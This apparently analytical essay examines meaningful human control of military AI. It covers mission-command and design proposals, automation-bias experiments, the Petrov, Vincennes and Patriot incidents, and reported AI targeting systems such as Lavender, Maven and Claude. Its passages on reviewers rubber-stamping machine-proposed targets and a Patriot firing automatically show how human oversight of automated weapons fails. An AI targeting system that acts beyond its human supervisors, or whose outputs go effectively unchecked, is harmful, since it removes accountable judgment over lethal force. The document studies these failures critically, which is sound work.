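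*Meaningful Human Command* focuses on the commander instead. It draws on Australian doctrine, in which control is a fairly narrow authority over how subordinates carry out orders, while command includes responsibility, accountability and leadership. Under what Western militaries call mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and lets subordinates work out the method. The paper argues that meaningful human control assumes that people micromanage machines with little autonomy, and that it will become more restrictive as machines improve.

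That criticism fits ICRAC's demand for constant awareness of the target area, but it is less convincing against tracking and tracing, which allow a great deal of delegation. Command also requires more of the machine, because an order to keep a strait open works only if the recipient understands its purpose. The paper answers "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

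Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, would build human authority into the software. They call "human in the loop" too thin a safeguard and want systems to have four properties:

- **Contestability:** authorised people can reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work.
- **Traceability:** they can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
- **Escalation:** unclear or high-stakes cases go automatically to someone more senior.
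- **Non-self-execution:** no output can trigger the use of force by itself.

Contestability would give the operator the missing power to refuse. Traceability would supply some of the missing information, but it differs from what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because a system could keep perfect records even if nobody understood it or accepted responsibility for it. Non-self-execution would rule out the ship's gun in automatic mode, which makes this proposal much stricter than the others.

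Wei and Shu also describe an influence that the loop terms leave out. A private company that supplies the model can update it, restrict its use or withdraw it. An officer might then approve every attack while the company's choices determined which options appeared on the screen. Their paper is conceptual and promotes their own architecture, so it provides no evidence that the four properties would hold under the pressure of combat.

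### Control exercised beforehand

Certification moves much of the human decision to a time before anyone uses the weapon. A more general argument holds that decisions made beforehand can be enough, even when the human is out of the loop during the attack. It can be set out in five premises:

1. Controlling an outcome doesn't require acting at the moment it happens.
2. Before launching a weapon, people can choose what type of target it may attack, where, and for how long.
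3. They can know enough about the weapon and the area to foresee that, within these limits, it will attack what they want it to attack and very little else.
4. Nothing that would change their decision will happen before the weapon stops.
5. At least one of them understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for what it does.

The weapon satisfies the tracking condition if premises 2 to 4 are true, and the tracing condition if premise 5 is true. If it satisfies both, it is under meaningful human control, even though nobody can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by Roorda, who thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can provide the necessary control.

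Premise 1 is hard to reject entirely. An artillery crew controls where a shell lands, although nobody can steer it in flight. But the scholar Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and Article 36 says that setting the parameters of a mission is clearly not enough. Its best reason has more to do with the number of attacks than with the delay. Someone weighing civilian harm against military advantage has to judge a particular attack. A captain can do that beforehand when sending a weapon against one warship, but if the weapon is sent to attack any warship it finds in the next month, the captain would have to judge attacks whose circumstances nobody knows yet.

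Premise 3 is demanding for commanders. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, writes that a general would have to consider, among other things, the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure requires it. They agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the attack in space or time, but they don't agree that today's procedures will be enough for every future weapon.

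Premise 4 becomes less plausible the longer a weapon operates. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance in any hour of an event that would make the captain call off the attack, such as a ferry entering the area. For a shell that is in the air for one minute, the chance of such an event is about 1 in 6,000. For a weapon that searches for a day it is about 21%, and for a week about 82%. The duty to cancel an attack offers little protection, because without a radio link the captain can neither learn what the weapon has found nor call it back. Engineers can program the weapon to break off when it detects a ferry, but only if they anticipated that a ferry might enter the area.

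The size of the area matters for the same reason. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes using time, geography and discernment to judge whether a weapon is under meaningful control.

The argument is therefore convincing for a defence gun that a well-trained crew switches on for ten minutes over empty sea, even if nobody could react in time to stop a particular shot. It fails for a mine that stays in the ground for decades, and probably for an armed vessel that patrols a shipping lane for a month without a radio link.

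### DiNapoli's case for human control

DiNapoli only partly opposes the argument. He wants the US Department of Defense to require meaningful human control wherever it uses AI in targeting, including in software that proposes targets. The department's directive on autonomous weapons mostly leaves out such software. The US government has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks and prefers "human judgment". DiNapoli thinks the department already applies something close to his standard in practice.

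In his definition, control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, taking part in its operation, or supervising it. Less involvement in one of these ways requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking with two small children. The father can trust his own child to stop at the road because he has taught her to, but he may need to hold the hand of the neighbour's child.

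DiNapoli doesn't think meaningful control requires the power to intervene in each attack, partly because many countries already use defensive weapons without that power. He argues that even a C-RAM in fully automatic mode can be under such control, since the engineers who wrote its software built their judgment into it. An operator needn't understand the code, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without understanding Newton's physics. But if the developers don't understand how a system arrives at its list of targets, the operator only appears to have control. Testing can supply some of that understanding, and DiNapoli points out that Kepler described the motion of the planets correctly decades before Newton explained it.

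All this is compatible with control exercised beforehand, but DiNapoli disagrees with many supporters of that view about the purpose of control. He thinks machines may come to assess distinction and proportionality better than people do, in which case human control might no longer be needed to keep attacks lawful. He thinks it would still be needed because people on one side of a war have to recognise the humanity of those on the other.

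DiNapoli's example is an autonomous Reaper drone following a group of enemy fighters through a city. The group turns into a quieter street with a few civilians nearby, and in one more block it will reach a clearing with none. The drone fires in the quieter street, killing the fighters and several civilians. DiNapoli stipulates that the attack is lawful, since the civilian deaths are not excessive and the drone had already waited for the crowd to thin, but a person might have waited a little longer.

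The example is a problem for DiNapoli's own definition. If engineers had designed and tested the drone thoroughly, they might well have understood and shaped its behaviour, and the attack would then count as being under meaningful human control. To exclude it, he would have to require that a person be able to delay the shot, which his definition doesn't do. Alternatively, the engineers could program the drone to wait whenever waiting would save civilians without much military disadvantage. Someone who favours exercising control beforehand would choose the second option. That seems a good answer in this case, but it is less satisfactory for acts of mercy that nobody has thought of in advance.

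DiNapoli regards the flexibility of his standard as a strength and compares it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. But courts have worked out what counts as reasonable over a very large number of public cases. Few military strikes reach a court, and much of the evidence about them is secret, so armed forces would mostly have to decide for themselves whether their control had been meaningful.

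## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

An officer who must approve each shot that a ship's system recommends makes the shots more accurate only if the officer is more likely to reject wrong recommendations than right ones. Psychologists first studied how well people do this by testing students in simple flight simulators, and have since run studies with military cadets and AI advisers. Armed forces have also investigated cases in which people trusted or doubted a warning system when many lives were at stake.

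Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as when a display labels an airliner hostile and an officer approves a missile launch despite the plane's civilian transponder code. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgment. An officer who ignores a real alarm after three false ones in a week may be showing algorithm aversion.

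People can follow wrong advice without being biased. If a ship's computer is right 999 times in 1,000, an officer with no other information should follow it, and will occasionally be wrong. An experiment can show bias only if the participants had some way to tell that the advice was wrong.

### Missed events and wrong prompts

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on whether people catch machine errors. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the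 map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the result as a warning about cockpit design. But students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events overall, compared with 84% for students without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, though people working without it hardly ever made the kind it caused.

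The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that they had stopped looking, even though they knew the aid was fallible. Professional pilots also made such errors in simulated flights run by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, so the errors aren't limited to students working for course credit, who may not be very vigilant.

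In 2004 Cummings examined the problem in time-critical military decisions, using a simple prototype of a decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the tests showed signs of automation bias. Cummings explained that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. Tests of an early prototype are weak evidence of how trained controllers would do with a finished system, but her explanation fits what Skitka's students did.

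### Advice about aircraft, targets and faces

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

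About 20% of people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% of those with a moderate amount and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. However, these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the most knowledgeable group may have ignored more good advice as well as more bad advice.

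Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and counted the errors directly. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested rather than untested, a distinction that made little difference to the civilians.

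This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, volunteered for the study, and took part three years later, in 2025. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, since participants always had to classify an aircraft already on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it does. If so, participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

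The most alarming results come from simulated drone strikes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 135 and 423 people. Participants quickly saw eight pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its answers were actually random.

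When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. They were somewhat less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen.

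Participants couldn't check the robot's reliability because nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Someone who is right 72% of the time should defer to an adviser who is right more often, if their errors are independent. Participants in the second experiment, who were asked to compare themselves with the robot, rated it as better at the task. Their mistake was to assume it was competent without evidence. An officer given an untested system might make the same mistake, but an officer with a second sensor and a system that had done well in tests would have some evidence for trusting it.

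People can distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, according to *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included researchers from the UK's defence laboratory, asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated and gave them guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. On average, participants agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. In earlier research, people without guidance got about 67% right, which would mean about 13 errors on 40 faces. The wrong guidance therefore led to about four more errors, which roughly cancelled the gain from the right guidance.

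Whether the guidance supposedly came from an AI or from people made no significant difference. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for 62 US military cadets, who each had a robot or a human assistant for three months of command exercises. The cadets then faced an imaginary choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so the study measures influence rather than error. The results suggest that some of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser.

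Few of these experiments used a current AI model, and several used no AI at all because the researchers wrote the advice themselves. One exception is a randomised trial, cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, in which doctors using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. A wrong answer may be harder to catch when a model gives fluent reasons for it than when it is only a label on a screen, but experiments with made-up labels can't test this.

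### When a person and an AI decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as is usual with a human in the loop.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. It beat both by 0.46 where people were better at the task than the AI, while adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better.

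In one of the experiments, for example, the AI classified pictures of birds correctly 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. On another task in that experiment, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55% and the two together 69%. The people judging reviews mostly didn't know when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this knowledge comes with being good at the task itself.

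This is a problem for human review as a long-term safeguard. The experiments date from before July 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. The average result suggests that a reviewer is most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one on those tasks. With a weapon, though, the severity of errors matters as well as average accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten shots at decoys but stops one shot at an airliner may be worth having, and most of these experiments counted every mistake equally.

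The design of the experiments may also make the conclusion too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each decision. Without that feedback, people can't discover when the AI tends to be wrong. When participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, by 0.3, though the uncertainty range included no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

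### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the 900 good ones. The reviewer then accepts 50 wrong and 855 good recommendations, so 5.5% of the accepted ones are wrong. If the reviewer instead catches only a tenth of the errors, 90 get through and 9.5% of the accepted recommendations are wrong, barely below the 10% without any review.

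| Share of wrong ones caught | Share of good ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Good ones lost | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 10.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 50 | 270 | 7.4% |

In general, if a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and rejects a share *f* of the good ones, the ratio of wrong to good among those accepted changes by this factor:

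(1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)

Review therefore improves the mix only if *c* is greater than *f*. If a reviewer rejects recommendations at random, *c* and *f* are equal, and review reduces the number of attacks without improving the mix.

Pearson's participants, judged as reviewers, rejected about 57% of the wrong guidance and 24% of the right guidance. Applied to the 1,000 recommendations, those rates would reduce the share of errors among accepted recommendations to about 6%, but about 218 good recommendations would be rejected. If each of these was a chance to stop an incoming missile, the crew might prefer no review. The rates would probably differ in practice, because half of Pearson's guidance was wrong, and people are likely to check a system less when it is right 90% of the time. Kahn and colleagues note that earlier research found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than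 with ones whose accuracy varied.

Adding a second reviewer with the same rates as those in the first row of the table would reduce errors from 5.5% to 3% if the two made their mistakes independently. But their mistakes may well be correlated, because both might be misled by the same faulty label on the same display, or each might leave the checking to the other. Adding reviewers also doesn't help catch an attacker that the system left off its list if they only check the list.

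### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The three best-known incidents all involved automated systems rather than trained models. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. A missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour, and the leadership would need much of that time. Petrov reported a false alarm after roughly five minutes.

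Petrov knew that the system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. He also expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although they could detect missiles only later in flight. He later said that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even at the time. Soviet investigators found that the satellite's sensors had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust. By his own account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

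Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, is often cited as proof of the value of a human in the loop. He could consider whether the reported attack made sense as an American plan, which the warning program couldn't do. He could also wait to see whether ground radar confirmed the attack. But most of the details come from interviews he gave years later, and his own estimate of the odds, about 50-50, suggests that another officer could easily have decided differently. His job was to pass on warnings, so others would still have had to decide whether to launch.

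### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis, the ship's combat system, had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings show an airliner climbing steadily and giving a civilian transponder code. The crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and had given a military code. The crew knew Iran had fighters at the airport. The aircraft hadn't answered repeated radio warnings, but most of these went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. One officer said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between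 learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis worked as designed. It concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack probably led the crew to misread accurate data. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the electronic query aimed at the airport. The inquiry considered the captain's decision reasonable given what his crew had told him.

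Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. That goes further than the inquiry's findings. Aegis supplied the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code but left the crew to identify it. They misread the evidence rather than rejecting a correct answer from the machine.

Work blames mental overload, since the officers were dealing with gunboats and a supposed air attack at once, and thinks better software for combining the data might have prevented the shootdown. That might have worked if the crew had believed the software. A clear label of "airliner" would have been hard to misread, but a crew convinced it was under attack could still have dismissed it as a fault or a trick.

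### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries twice shot down allied aircraft. The Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles, and it can fire automatically while its crew supervises.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft sent no signal identifying it as friendly, and its track seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

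The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the battery's crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its course changed.

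On 2 April the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar had locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone.

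The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, the operating procedures were largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. Such reliance on automation suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy launched nine ballistic missile attacks, or more than 4,000 flights for each attack, so false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new displays, software and training.

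Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that defaulted to automatic settings. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to examine how an organisation's policies and procedures create bias. This account seems fairer than blaming the crew that shot down the Tornado for trusting a computer, since they followed their training and had only a minute to act and no other source to consult.

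Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, and argue that such failures reveal a wider problem. As militaries automated more of the work, operators became supervisors who had little to do most of the time but had to judge a complicated machine's output within moments when something went wrong. To do that, they needed to understand how the system worked, know what was happening around it, and have a real chance to question it, but Bode and Watts found that they often lacked these things. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites their work for the point that some controllers already feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

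They also argue that by treating these systems as acceptable, states have gradually lowered the standard of human control they expect in practice. This is plausible, but evidence from accidents can't show how often supervisors fail, because inquiries seldom examine cases where an operator cancelled a bad engagement.

### What improves review

Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission in a second experiment by Skitka's team. The experiment gave three kinds of instruction to 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones out of six. Those told they must check followed 3.31, which wasn't a reliable improvement. Those taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. None of the training reduced errors of omission. Neither adding a second crew member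 nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction affected either kind of error.

Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The experiment tested them immediately after training, so it can't show whether the effect of the training would last through months of routine watches. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough either, since radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when software gives them wrong suggestions.

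A sense of responsibility may help too. The pilots in Mosier's study who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But trying to make pilots feel accountable didn't significantly improve their performance. Conscientious pilots may simply feel more responsible and also check more, so the study gives little reason to think that threatening an officer with blame would reduce errors.

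Reducing the workload should free time for checking, and the *Vincennes* shows the harm overload can do, but direct evidence for this benefit is more limited. Skitka's students steered no better with the aid than without it, and found the session just as hard. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, software that pointed out possible underwater threats didn't improve alert operators' detection. Tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, so a commander can't rely on a tired officer to know when to ask for help.

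The interface affects what people can check. The *Vincennes*'s large displays didn't show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. CSET warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users, and recommends consistent designs so that experienced users don't make mistakes after an upgrade. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explaining the AI's answer, and Berger's reanalysis suggests that explanations help mainly when people also find out whether the AI was right.

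Another option is to have the person decide before seeing the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people matched faces much less accurately when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that using the AI as a second opinion reduces overreliance. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will keep to their own judgment, but it does reveal any disagreement, which can trigger a further check.

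A human check is most useful when it draws on information the machine didn't use. Petrov could compare the satellite's report with ground radar. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, near the *Vincennes*, judged the airliner to be no threat, but his view didn't stop the *Vincennes* from shooting it down. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had almost nothing to compare their system with. The reasoning is sound as long as the two sources have different weaknesses, but the military evidence for it comes mainly from a few incidents rather than from experiments that varied how much independent information people had.

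Feedback is harder to provide in war, where nobody may learn for months whether the software identified a target correctly. Armed forces could address this problem by inserting test cases with known answers into ordinary work. Airport security already does this. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A navy could similarly mix wrong recommendations into a simulated watch. Officers would get practice at disagreeing with the machine, and the navy would learn what share of wrong recommendations they catch.

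## Approving targets that an AI system proposes

The officer on the ship has to judge one aircraft already on the radar. Officers who plan air strikes may instead work through a list of people or buildings, many of which nobody would have considered if software hadn't proposed them. They authorise each strike, so a human is in the loop. Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran give some idea of what that authorisation involves, but they are incomplete and partly disputed.

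### From scattered data to a list

A decision-support system for targeting first works out which records refer to the same thing, a step called data fusion. A satellite picture, an intercepted call and an informant's report may all concern one building but give it different names and slightly different coordinates. The software matches these records and attaches them to a single map entry. Maven does this with data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, according to Foreign Policy in Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

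Fusing data from several sources can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a building is a military headquarters, and that soldiers are nine times as likely to be reported there if it is a headquarters as if it is not. One report raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent report raises it to 90%. If the second report merely copied the first, the chance is still 50%, but the software will show 90% unless it can trace where both reports came from.

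The system then scores each entry, often with a trained model, and ranks those above a cut-off that someone has chosen. It may also suggest how to attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. Finally, an officer sees an entry with a location and some supporting evidence, and approves or rejects it.

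Because an officer must approve each target, the system falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. Yet it can have more influence than the officer over who is struck. If the software picks 50 buildings out of 1,000 and the officer rejects five, the software has ruled out 950 buildings and the officer five. The officer may never learn that one of the 950 was a better target, or that a slightly different cut-off would have kept a family's house off the list.

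### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations about such a system come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) adds that Lavender gave people scores from 1 to 100, and that its training data reportedly included civil defence workers. If so, the model may have learned to treat a rescue worker's contacts and movements as signs of militancy.

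According to the same sources, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The sources also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

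Two other systems reportedly worked alongside Lavender. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people. According to an earlier +972 investigation, recounted in The Conversation, it generated targets "almost automatically". Abraham told Democracy Now! that the other system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on Lavender's list so that the military could strike them when they were at home at night with their families. An officer can't learn who else is in the house by confirming that the target is a man.

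The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It describes its information systems as tools for analysts, who it says must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It also rejects "outright" any suggestion of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

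The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is for. They conflict less about review, because the military describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what officers did. Both descriptions of review could be true if officers ignored the rules. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. It still finds that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

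### What 20 seconds per person amounts to

If the reported figures are right, reviewing the whole list once would take:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

Ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour shifts. The table shows how the total grows with more careful review.

| Time per person | Total review time | Working days for ten officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2.6 |
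| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 39 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 231 |

Fifty officers could have spent half an hour reviewing each person on the list and finished in about 46 working days. A large army could manage that much work, so the length of the list alone doesn't explain a 20-second review. Commanders would also have had to want the targets quickly or be short of people to check them.

The 206 hours indicate the scale of the reviewing, not the time officers actually spent on it. The system reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people, but nobody has shown that officers reviewed or attacked all of them. Some reviews may have taken much longer than 20 seconds.

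An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 wrong entries. Abraham reports that the rate came from a manual check of several hundred entries. If the sample was 300, sampling error alone would put the number of wrong entries in the full list anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The check measured whether people belonged to a militant group, but that doesn't determine whether an attack on them would be lawful, which depends partly on the expected harm to others.

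Errors probably weren't spread evenly over the list either. If higher scores are more reliable, entries just above the cut-off will be wrong more often than average. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring people (5%) were wrong entries. The other 2,700 errors would then be among the remaining 17,000 people, an error rate of nearly 16%. An officer who knew only the 10% average would trust the lowest-scoring entries too much.

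Checking that a target is male would remove few of these errors, because a man whom the software had mistaken for a militant would pass. If one in 20 of the 3,700 wrong entries concerned a woman (an invented figure), the check would catch 185 and leave 3,515.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used AI in targeting on a much larger scale in 2026. On 28 February, it and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System. The US software company Palantir builds the system. Foreign Policy in Focus, citing Reuters, puts the number of US strikes at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which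 is meant to secure its long-term funding.

According to The Decoder, which cites earlier press reports, Palantir had also built Anthropic's large language model, Claude, into Maven, and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic and the Pentagon were by then in a public dispute over limits on Claude's military use. The reports don't make clear what a suggestion from Claude consisted of. A reviewer would have far more to check if Claude had found a new target in raw intelligence than if it had summarised the file on a naval base that planners chose years ago.

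A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent much longer than that reviewing each target, because many can work at once and a military that has planned for a war can approve fixed targets months ahead. Half an hour of review for each target would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. The pace makes rushed reviews more likely, especially for targets found during the fighting, but it doesn't prove that reviews were rushed.

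### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, but Iranian state media have given higher figures. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

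A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public (2026). Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed that information to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building was no longer a naval facility and flagged the change. But the people who needed the analyst's note never saw it, partly because the military's systems didn't exchange data, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times.

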